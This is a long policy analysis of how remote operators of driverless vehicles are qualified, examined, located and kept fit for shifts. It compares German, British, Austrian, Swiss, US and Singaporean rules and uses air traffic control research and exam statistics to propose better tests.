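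Evidence from practice could settle some of this, but Germany has hardly any. Using figures that the federal motor transport authority supplied in April 2026, the research service found that no company had yet moved a Level 4 pilot into regular operation. *9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026) describes Monheim's autonomous buses, which had an operator on board until the service ended in September 2025. By then they had carried about 120,000 passengers and covered more than 300,000 kilometres.

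The testing rules contribute to this gap. During tests of autonomous functions, the AFGBV requires the Technical Supervision to be on site. Staff can therefore learn how the vehicle behaves, but they get no practice at opening the camera view of a street they have never seen. Bitkom wants to allow driverless tests, at first in the period between the vehicle's approval and the approval of its operating area. But remote staff with no experience would then be the only human backup. It would be safer to keep a passive person on board while someone at the centre handles every request, so that the remote staff gain experience before anybody depends on them.

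The research service concludes from studies and industry statements that the biggest obstacle to driverless services is the lack of internationally harmonised law and technical standards, not the staffing rules. For now, EU-wide type approval for Level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500. VDV, the German association of public transport operators, said in 2025 that driverless regular service was already possible in principle and only details needed adjusting, some of which would require more experience.

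### Changes under way in Germany

A law of 12 May 2026 amended the AFGBV but left the degree rule in place. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has approved a Fifth Act amending the Road Traffic Act. According to the research service, the bill merges two terms for vehicles whose driver is still on board into one, "automated driving". This change does not affect control centres.

In its *Entwurf einer Verordnung zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2026), a draft from May, the transport ministry proposes to cut red tape by amending 16 regulations, but not the AFGBV. To relieve the shortage of drivers, it would abolish the nationwide test of professional knowledge for taxi and hire-car drivers and let each state decide whether to keep one. The ministry is preparing a separate bill for changes that need an act of parliament.

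Because of this division, Bitkom's demand to ease the degree requirement could be met much sooner than its demand to allow a corporate Technical Supervision. The degree requirement is in an ordinance, which the ministry can change with the consent of the Bundesrat. The rule that the Technical Supervision must be a natural person is also in the Road Traffic Act, so parliament would have to change it.

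Kellerhoff reports that the Bundesrat passed a resolution on 20 November 2026 calling for larger model regions, including some that cross state borders, to speed up the move to regular operation. A transitional arrangement that allows individual exemptions from vehicle rules for remote driving ends on 31 December 2026. After that the remote driving ordinance takes priority, so companies that have worked under exemptions will have to meet its requirements for drivers.

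### Putting the duty on the company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator, normally a company, must detect and respond to problems during journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The detailed licensing rules are still to come. In the meantime, companies can apply for permits under a separate scheme for automated passenger services, which the government brought forward to 2026 so that pilots could begin early.

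This duty has the advantage of covering the whole system. A company cannot meet it by hiring someone with the right certificate and then giving them too many cars, out-of-date video and no stop button. The regulator can look at staffing, equipment and handovers together. Most of the failures in the San Francisco power cut were in these areas, and better-qualified agents would not have prevented them.

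A general duty is weak because it does not define what is good enough, for either the company or the regulator. Each company sets its own standard, and outsiders cannot compare them. When disclosure is voluntary, companies can withhold the information, as seven American companies did when they refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in. A licensing scheme based on a company duty needs reporting rules, or the regulator will find out about weak training from accidents.

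California has long placed duties on the company and set conditions for its staff. Under its 2018 rules for testing without a driver, the manufacturer had to train remote operators and certify that each one held a licence for the type of vehicle and had completed what was, by its own judgement, enough training to do the job safely. More recent Californian rules set a measurable requirement for the company, which must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Bitkom recommends California's protocol for dealing with emergency services as a model for Germany, where it finds no specific rules on how crews at the scene interact with the vehicle or the Technical Supervision.

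A time limit like this is easy to measure and enforce, but it covers only the response time, and an operator who answers in ten seconds may still be unable to find the car.

Austria is trying a staged approach. Its transport ministry sent a draft amendment of the national ordinance on automated driving out for consultation on 1 December 2026 (OTS, *Fortschritte in automatisierter Mobilität nur gemeinsam mit Wirtschaft, Forschung und Politik möglich*, 2026). krone.at's *Österreich ebnet den Weg für autonome Fahrzeuge* describes three phases. In the first, a driver must be on board. After two months without major incidents, an operator shares responsibility with the driver. In the last, only the operator remains, watching the vehicle from the control centre. The consultation runs until 8 January, and a law for regular operation should follow in early 2028.

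The middle phase is a good idea, because the operator can learn the work while somebody in the vehicle can still correct a mistake. Two months without a major incident in the first phase is no evidence of the operator's ability, because the driver on board is responsible, and it is only weak evidence that the vehicle is safe. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if no incident occurs over a certain distance, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below three per that distance. Ten vehicles that each cover 100 kilometres a day travel 60,000 kilometres in two months, so a clean record would still be compatible with a major incident every 20,000 kilometres.

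The condition for moving to the final phase should therefore be based on the operator's own work, such as the share of unsafe proposals the operator rejected while the driver was still on board. Real unsafe proposals will be rare, so the company would have to add artificial ones in a simulator.

In Switzerland, an ordinance in force since March 2025 allows driverless vehicles on routes that the authorities have approved, with an operator monitoring them from a control centre. Because the authorities approve each route separately, they can ask whether the operators know it.

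### Where the operator may sit

German law requires both the remote driver and the station to be in Germany. Sections 13 and 14 of the AFGBV contain no such condition for the Technical Supervision or its helpers. In Britain, the Law Commission advised the government in 2023 to prohibit remote driving from abroad until there are international agreements on enforcement.

In the United States, the dispute is about remote assistants. Waymo confirmed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its agents work in the Philippines. Senator Markey objected that they might act on outdated information, that the connection could be vulnerable to attack, and that people abroad might not have an American driving licence. Waymo says its agents give advice and do not drive, but the school bus incident in Austin weakens that defence.

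Latency is a reason not to drive a car remotely from another continent, but it does not explain why a remote driver in Salzburg may not drive a car in Munich. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre. San Francisco is about 11,000 kilometres from Manila, so sending the picture one way and the command back takes at least 0.11 seconds. That is more than half of the 0.2 seconds that Germany normally allows, before the cameras, computers and mobile network add any delay. Over 1,000 kilometres, the round trip takes only 0.01 seconds.

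The better explanation is enforcement. The remote driver is legally the driver, and a German authority can forbid that person to drive. It would struggle to enforce a ban on someone in another country, or to question them after a crash.

For remote assistants, a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a request that takes about a minute. It matters more whether they know the local rules and can recognise what is on the screen, and the country they work in is a poor guide to that. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the error. One case cannot show that location is irrelevant, but an employer would learn more from testing agents on school bus scenes from Texas than from knowing where they work. Someone who has never seen an American school bus would probably need more training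 to pass the test.

Some tasks justify keeping staff in the country. A person who speaks to the police after a crash may have to give evidence later, and has to know how the local emergency services work. A law that required staff to be in the country only for such tasks, as Waymo does, would be easier to defend than a general ban on staff abroad, provided it also set out who is responsible for mistakes made abroad.

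### What standards contribute

The German ordinances rely on technical standards for many things, but their sections on the operator's qualifications do not refer to any standard for the operator's competence. The remote driving ordinance refers to two international vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, in its equipment requirements. Both ordinances accept a third, ISO 9001, as evidence that the keeper manages its documents properly.

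Existing standards and guides on remote operation deal largely with vocabulary and good practice. J3016 defines remote assistance and remote driving but sets no qualifications for either. ISO is working on a classification of remote operation, which would help lawmakers whose definitions now conflict. BSI's Flex 1887, a guide to human factors in the remote operation of vehicles, makes recommendations to employers but sets no conditions for a licence. AVSC's best practice of August 2026 comes closest to specifying the operator, but it is voluntary, and no road standard yet matches the maritime tables of competences.

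Bitkom suggests that Germany use J3016 and AVSC's 2023 guidance to divide the Technical Supervision's work into dealing with vehicles and dealing with people. The division would be useful because staff who only reassure passengers do not need an engineering degree. But the 2023 guidance also assumes that remote assistance is not safety-critical, so adopting all of it could lead to lighter requirements for the people who approve manoeuvres into oncoming traffic. It would be safer to adopt only the division of tasks and decide separately which of them are safety-critical.

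German law's use of ISO 9001 offers a better pattern. The AFGBV requires state-of-the-art document management and presumes that a keeper who follows the standard has achieved it, though a keeper may prove this in another way. Lawmakers could treat operator competence the same way. The law would state the duty, for example that operators reliably reject unsafe manoeuvres, and a standard would describe the test. Companies that passed it would have legal certainty, and experts could revise the test as the vehicles change without waiting for parliament. This first requires a standard with test scenes and pass marks, which companies with commercial interests should not write alone.

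### How the rules compare with the evidence

| Rules | Main method | What the person or company must show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Technical Supervision | Diploma | Engineering qualification, manufacturer's training, licence, clean record | Whether the person can judge a route |
| Germany, helpers | Performance | Three years' experience and a yearly practical test with simulated faults | Pass mark, and whether the test includes unsafe proposals |
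| Germany, remote drivers | Curriculum | Age, licence, health and eleven topics, then regular checks | Length of the course and standard of the checks |
| Austria, draft | Staged permission | Two months without major incidents before an operator shares responsibility | How well the operator works alone |
| Britain | Duty on the company | A licence, and responsibility for detecting and handling problems | Any standard for the individual |
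| California, 2018 testing rules | Duty on the company | Certified training and the right class of licence | What counts as enough training |

The limit of one vehicle per remote driver has the strongest support, because driving a car requires constant attention however well trained the driver is.

There are also good arguments for testing helpers' practical skills every year. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they have no chance to practise, and this applies to engineers as much as to their assistants. The research does not show that a year is the right interval, but it does suggest that the test should include more than simulated malfunctions, which check whether a person knows the procedure when a fault is obvious. The test should also include a few bad routes that look like good ones, and the Technical Supervision should take it too.

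Teaching operators about latency and cybersickness addresses real difficulties, but it does not replace practice at driving with latency. The evidence therefore gives little support to a course without any driving standard.

Requiring three years with a licence, a minimum age and a limit on penalty points is a reasonable precaution, but researchers have not tested these requirements for remote work. The ordinance's minimum age is the lowest that the experts in Maag and colleagues' study suggested. A short driving test in a real car would be better evidence of experience than three years with a licence. The engineering degree requirement has the weakest support for the task of releasing manoeuvres, and somewhat more for deciding whether a defective car can continue.

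The evidence is strongest on factors that depend on how the company organises the work, such as how long operators keep watch, what mix of tasks they do and how many requests they receive. Section 14 limits none of these. A fixed ratio of vehicles to operators, such as Chinese regulators once imposed, does not account for how often the vehicles request help.

A limit on the rate of requests would fit the evidence better. Before granting a permit, the authority could ask the company what rate of requests it has tested its operators at, and how often they rejected unsafe routes at that rate. The permit would then set this rate as the maximum, and the company would have to bring in more staff or take vehicles off the road whenever requests exceeded it.

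## Training, testing and keeping operators competent

If a permit caps a centre at the request rate its operators have handled in a test, the cap is only as reliable as the test. Companies that run driverless vehicles have no common test, and each decides for itself when a trainee is ready. Air traffic control has selected and trained people for a comparable job for decades, and its records show how much an employer can predict about a recruit at the time of hiring.

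### What a selection test can predict

In 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began giving applicants for air traffic controller jobs a computerised aptitude test called AT-SAT, which it has since replaced. Its eight parts included scanning a changing display for targets and directing aircraft in a simple radar simulation. Researchers first checked the test by comparing the scores of about 1,000 working controllers with ratings by colleagues and supervisors and with a computer-based measure of performance. The correlation was 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A later check on 302 tower controllers found a correlation of 0.42.

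The correlation for applicants was much lower, at 0.127. *The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery* (Broach, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) compared the test scores of 1,950 people whom the FAA hired between 2007 and 2009 with whether they became fully certified at their first facility, which usually takes two to three years. About 80% did. The study's model predicts that ten extra points on the test would raise an applicant's chance of certifying from 80% to about 87%, but this estimate is rough because the model fitted the data poorly.

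Part of the drop is statistical, because the FAA hired mostly people from the top score band, and a test cannot separate people well when nearly all of them scored high. Correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.188. The data also leave out trainees who failed the FAA's academy course, and certification depends partly on the training. Still, a robotaxi company that tries its entry test on its current agents could get an encouraging figure that does not hold for applicants.

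Early training results may be a better guide. Conzelmann, Heintz and Eißfeldt (2011) studied trainee air traffic controllers, 81% of whom succeeded. Of the selection methods, tests of basic abilities and a semi-structured interview best predicted success. Trainees who did well in the first courses also tended to do well later, while those who repeated exams or switched courses were more likely to fail. Dutch air traffic control developed a half-day work sample that predicted fairly well how candidates did in a five-week selection course. A remote control centre could similarly give applicants an hour of simulated requests.

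The American companies' entry requirements look sensible, but the companies have published no evidence that operators who meet them give better answers. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. According to letters that Aurora and six other companies sent to Senator Markey, Aurora wants at least five years of driving history, Tesla wants three years with an American licence, and Zoox looks for computer and communication skills. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and prefers a degree in a related field.

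A company could check its requirements by keeping each applicant's scores and comparing them with that person's later errors. Even the FAA has not done this consistently for air traffic controllers. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that hiring and training a controller takes two to six years and loses many people, yet the FAA had no performance goals for the process. GAO had to combine the agency's records itself to follow people from application to certification.

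A robotaxi company would also need about 480 trainees to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.127. Few companies have that many, so most would have to pool their data.

### From the classroom to live requests

The seven letters describe similar training. Trainees start with theory, watch experienced staff, practise on a simulator and then handle live requests under supervision. The companies differ more in who signs a trainee off and what happens afterwards.

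| Company | Before working alone | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | Performance measures; investigation of errors |
| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulations scored on a fixed scale, then supervised work with live vehicles on private and public roads | Regular search of past sessions for poor ones; managers observe shifts |
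| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Success and handling time; ongoing training |
| Nuro | Structured qualification programme | Ongoing monitoring |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, a passing score and a team lead's approval | Weekly audits of selected sessions; random audits of requests |
| Waymo | Simulations with recorded events, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | Monthly coaching; recertification every six months |
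| Zoox | Training to California's rules | Regular tests and audits; live supervision |

These are the companies' own descriptions. Tesla says it requires a passing score, but none of the companies published a pass mark or a failure rate.

Two practices are worth copying. Waymo's software gives agents access only to the tools they are certified to use, and agents cannot change this themselves. This makes it harder for a supervisor with a long queue to give a difficult request to an unqualified agent. May Mobility turns sessions that agents handled badly into simulations so that others can learn from the mistakes.

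Supervised live work could also produce better evidence than an instructor's impression. The trainee could answer each request first, and the instructor could then answer it without seeing the trainee's answer. The software would send only the instructor's answer to the car and record whether the two agree. The car would wait a little longer, but the trainee's errors wouldn't reach it, and after a few weeks the centre would have a list of the requests that the trainee gets wrong. This works for questions and approvals, but trainees learning remote driving need a safety driver in the car, as at Vay, where Hans and colleagues suggest using measurements such as harsh braking to decide when a remote driver can drive without one.

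### Singapore's route from the car to the centre

Driverless shuttles carry passengers in Singapore's Punggol district, but they still need a safety operator in the vehicle. Operators are learning the work on board before anyone does it alone from a desk. The transport company ComfortDelGro sends its safety operators to Guangzhou for three weeks of hands-on training, and Sarah Ahmad, a supervisor at its competitor Grab, trained for a month, according to The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*. Ahmad, who used to drive private-hire cars part-time, is now also qualified to manage several vehicles from an operations centre. At ComfortDelGro, a fleet manager already oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators from a control centre.

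*Upskilling taxi and private-hire drivers for self-driving vehicles* (Loi, 2026) describes a government package to help these drivers change career, with long conversion programmes, short courses and career guidance. The programmes cover remote operator roles as well as on-board ones.

Future remote operators should use their time in the vehicle to learn how it normally behaves. On 17 January 2026 a ComfortDelGro vehicle without passengers moved into the next lane for no visible reason. It had detected an object that was not on the road. The safety operator took over, could not complete the manoeuvre in time and hit a road divider. The Straits Times' *Punggol self-driving vehicle’s collision due to human intervention* reports that, in a simulation, the vehicle completed the manoeuvre safely by itself. The company and the Land Transport Authority then reviewed when operators should step in,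 and three associations representing drivers and transport workers asked that staff get enough time to learn the systems.

A test that counts only missed dangers would leave out needless interventions by operators, which can also cause crashes. One collision shows that this can happen, but not how often operators step in needlessly.

### Building a fair test

The best source of test questions is the centre's own log. In a random sample of recent requests, each kind of problem appears about as often as it does in the job. The sample has to be recent because the job changes. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. A test drawn from its 2022 sessions would now mostly cover a problem its agents rarely handle.

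A random sample of cases will contain few dangerous ones, so the examiner has to add some, such as a school bus with one light hidden by a tree, or a proposed route that crosses a cyclist's path. Recorded video is enough for questions with a yes or no answer. But a recording does not change with the operator's actions, so a test in which the operator has to release a car and then decide whether to stop it needs a simulator where the car and the cyclist both move.

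Suppose two operators each judge 100 proposed routes, of which 20 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe routes rejected | Sound routes approved | Total correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 70% | 50 s |
| Operator B | 18 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 94% | 35 s |

B has a much better total score than A, but B sent two cars into danger and A sent none. A would leave 30 cars stuck unnecessarily, which blocks streets and uses up field crews. Adding up the marks hides both problems, so the test needs a separate limit for each kind of error, like the standard for crossing a solid line. Finishing well inside the time limit should earn no extra marks.

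Even separate scores overstate how well an operator will do at work if a fifth of the exam routes are unsafe, because danger is much rarer on the job. Given the dashcam results, an operator who rejects all 20 unsafe routes in an exam could well miss one after a thousand safe ones. To measure how operators perform during routine work, the centre has to plant test cases in it.

Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting images of prohibited items among the real scans. In a control centre, the software would occasionally insert a recorded request into the queue, log the answer instead of sending it to a car, and tell the operator afterwards that it was a test. It should not insert these requests when real cars are waiting. None of the seven letters describes planted requests.

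Planting requests also means operators see dangers more often, which probably keeps them more alert. This helps, but the measured error rate applies only while the planting continues. A centre that plants requests for a month cannot rely on that month's result once it stops.

### Why nobody can pass an exam in rare errors

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an operator gets fewer than 1% of safety-critical requests wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of answering n independent requests without an error is (1 − p)^n. The exam has to be long enough that an operator with a 1% error rate would get through it cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

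0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 correct answers in a row. At about a minute per request, that takes five hours without a break.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct answers needed, no errors allowed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about half an hour |
| 5% | 59 | about an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

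Such an exam would also fail many good operators. Someone with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail the 299-request exam about a quarter of the time. If the exam allows one error, it needs 473 requests to give the same confidence, and 92% of operators this good would pass. A fairer exam therefore has to be longer, and a short exam with a few trick questions cannot establish how often an operator makes rare errors.

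The calculation requires independent requests. Ten versions of the same van on the same street do not count as ten requests, because an operator who understands one will understand the rest. Trainees also tell later candidates what was in the exam, so the centre needs far more than 299 scenes to examine more than a few people.

An operator with a serious weakness can also meet the 1% limit. Suppose one request in 200 concerns a school bus, and an operator gets all of those wrong and everything else right. The operator's overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 299 requests would include no school bus 22% of the time. The limit therefore has to apply separately to each dangerous kind of request.

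No exam can cover that, so the centre has to use its live records. An operator who spends half of a seven-hour day on one-minute requests answers about 210 of them, of which roughly one involves a school bus. That operator would need well over a year of shifts to answer 299 school bus requests, while a hundred such operators would answer that many between them in three days. A centre can therefore learn quickly how often its staff as a whole get school buses wrong, but it needs planted requests or a long record to learn this about an individual.

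Reviewers checking these records should answer each request before seeing what the operator said, since people tend to agree with an answer that is already there. The centre should also measure how many errors its reviewers miss by including known errors in the records they check. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the number of clean records needed to rule out a 1% error rate rises from 299 to 373.

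Companies already review some of their records. Tesla audits random help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns. Neither company has published its error rates or the number of requests it reviews. Instant decertification protects passengers, but it may discourage agents from reporting a doubtful answer that no reviewer has noticed. It would be wise for companies to treat errors that agents report themselves more leniently than errors that reviewers find.

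Public crash records contain too little data to replace operator testing. In its first quarterly report, Singapore's Land Transport Authority counted 189,300 kilometres driven by 30 vehicles from January to September 2026 without an injury or death, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026). At 95% confidence, that rules out only rates above one injury crash per 63,000 kilometres. The safety operators on board also contributed to the record, so it is weak evidence of how the vehicles would perform with only remote help.

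### Skills that hardly anyone uses

Some skills never appear in the records. Waymo, for example, has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane on a high-speed road. A specially trained agent prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The first agent to do so will be relying only on practice, while traffic passes at full speed.

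Waymo recertifies all its agents every six months, and Germany tests the Technical Supervision's helpers once a year. A single interval for every skill is easy to administer, but people forget skills they rarely use sooner than those they use every day. An agent who answers the same type of question 100 times a day may need correction but not a refresher, whereas one who might have to move a car slowly onto a hard shoulder probably needs to practise every few weeks.

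A centre can find the right interval between refresher courses by experiment. It could divide its operators into three groups, test one group without warning a month after their last practice, another after three months and the third after six, and choose the longest gap after which operators still meet the standard. The test has to come before the refresher course, because testing operators straight after training would not measure how well they retain their skills.

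The software can also record when each operator last used each command, and withdraw access after too long a gap. This would cover people who have qualified but not yet started the job. For example, Sarah Ahmad in Singapore can hold her remote operator certificate long before a shuttle runs without staff on board, and she should prove her skills again when one does.

### New screens and new software

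Some of an operator's competence carries over from one company to the next. Operators can judge whether a van will soon move, anticipate what a cyclist is likely to do and calm a passenger whatever system they use, but they have to learn where each system's stop command is, how to read distance from its cameras and whether the car checks for oncoming traffic. The ROADS results differed so much between input methods that a pass with one is weak evidence of competence with another.

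When an agent moves between companies, the most dangerous difference is whether the car checks the routes the agent approves, because the screen may not show it. At one company, the car refuses any route into oncoming traffic, so agents can approve routes quickly. An agent who keeps this habit at a company whose cars do not check could cause a crash by approving a route that the first company's car would have refused.

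According to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), operators in Singapore have to learn left-hand drive because the driver's seat in these vehicles is on the opposite side from what local drivers are used to. Ahmad had to adjust her sense of where the vehicle was in traffic.

Air traffic control has a good rule for operators who change employers. The FAA lets experienced controllers from the military and elsewhere skip the aptitude test and the academy, but they still train on the job at their new facility before certifying there. In a similar scheme for road vehicles, a certificate in traffic judgement and communication would carry over between employers. The new employer would test operators on its own controls, its vehicles' behaviour and its streets.

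Software updates raise the same issue inside one company. Zoox gives its staff additional training when it changes its tools or extends its service area. But the vehicle's behaviour can change while the operator's screen stays the same. In autumn 2026 a ComfortDelGro vehicle stopped inside a yellow box, where vehicles must not wait, and the safety operator reported it. The company then released a software fix. Operators who had learned to expect the fault should be told that it has been fixed and that they should report it if it comes back.

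| Change | What operators should do before using it |
|---|---|
| New wording, layout or default answer for a request | Repeat the test for that type of request |
| The car now checks, or stops checking, something the operator used to check | Training, then the test with unsafe routes |
| New type of request | Full training and sign-off for it |
| New city or country | Test on local rules, signs and streets |
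| Faster software with the same screen and behaviour | Nothing, but reviewers look at a larger sample for a few weeks |

The effect of small changes to a screen is easy to underestimate. If the "No" button moves to where "Yes" used to be, operators will give wrong answers even though they have nothing new to understand. A company can check for such errors cheaply before release by having a few operators work through old recorded requests on the new version and comparing their errors with those on the old one.

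### Who should hold the exam

At present the companies train their operators, examine them and decide who passes, for good reasons. Only the company knows its software well enough to test people on it, and only the company has the log of real requests. It can also change the exam on the day it changes the vehicle. A public examiner would struggle to keep up with seven different systems that change every few weeks.

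The companies also have a reason to be lenient with trainees, because a centre that is short of staff benefits when more of them pass. A surge in requests makes the shortage worse. No company publishes its pass mark, so outsiders could not tell if one lowered it.

Waymo has opened its remote assistance programme to outside scrutiny more than other companies have. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spending several days at a centre to watch training and daily work. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed that its practices follow the 2023 AVSC best practice. This is useful evidence that the company does what its procedures require. But the audit does not show how often agents give wrong answers, and an agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin a few weeks after Waymo announced the audit. The best practice was also written by companies in the industry,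 notably Aurora.

Public control does not solve the problem by itself either. The FAA selects, trains and certifies its own air traffic controllers, but GAO found that the agency did not consistently use its data to judge the results.

Dividing the work between the company and an independent examiner seems better than giving it all to one of them. The company would train operators and test them on its own controls. The examiner would keep a bank of scenes that no trainee has seen, use them to test traffic judgement, and draw its own sample of closed requests from the company's log. It would then publish each company's error rates by type of request. Regulators could use these to compare companies, and the pooled data, which no single company has, could be used to check whether entry requirements work.

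The companies will object that error rates are trade secrets, as they did when Senator Markey asked how often their staff step in. Airlines and hospitals have made similar arguments about their records. A regulator could start by collecting the figures confidentially. In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he was preparing a bill that would set standards for remote operators' qualifications, their location and the delay on the link, and would impose reporting requirements on the companies. The announcement did not say who would examine the operators.

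### Fit for the shift

Competent operators still make mistakes when they are tired, and shifts differ widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days, then have the rest of the week off, and average 42 hours a week. Tesla's operators spend about 7.5 hours a day in their seats for at most five days in a row, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. May Mobility's staff work just under seven hours a shift, plus breaks totalling 80 minutes.

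The advantage of 12-hour shifts over eight-hour shifts is that they need two handovers a day instead of three, and a handover can leave a car with nobody responsible for it. But 12-hour shifts leave operators only 12 hours for travelling, eating and sleeping, which is hard to manage well over four nights in a row. Without figures on errors by hour of the shift, eight-hour shifts are the cautious choice.

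A centre that plants test requests can check whether operators make more errors late in a shift by comparing the share of unsafe routes they approve in their first hours and in their last. To have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one, it would need about 430 unsafe routes from each period, or nine per operator per period in a team of 48. If the rate is higher in the last hours, the centre has evidence for shortening the shift.

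An operator's fitness for work also varies from day to day, so limiting shift length is not enough. Before every shift, May Mobility asks its agents whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. The questions remind operators of the rule, but someone who needs the day's pay may answer falsely. A short reaction-time test at the start of the shift would be harder to fake.

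Whether staff report tiredness depends on how their employer responds. May Mobility describes its fatigue measures as non-disciplinary, and Aurora gives its staff time off for fatigue and forbids retaliation against people who report it. Tesla also lets operators stop if they report fatigue, but it immediately removes any operator it finds working while drowsy and may dismiss them. An operator who notices at 3 a.m. that they have been drowsy for an hour may therefore keep quiet. A company would probably learn of more tired operators if it protected anyone who reported fatigue, however late.

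Several companies test for drugs and alcohol. Nuro bases its regular tests on the rules of the US Department of Transportation, and Waymo tests 45% of its agents at random every three months. If each draw is independent, about 91% of agents face at least one random test a year. These tests detect substances well but cannot detect poor sleep, which is likely to be the more common problem.

A driving licence is not always a good test of whether someone is fit to be a remote operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Motional's agents hold American driving licences, except for a few who could not get one because of a physical disability. Motional's agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle, and a centre can test their eyesight and knowledge of the road rules directly.
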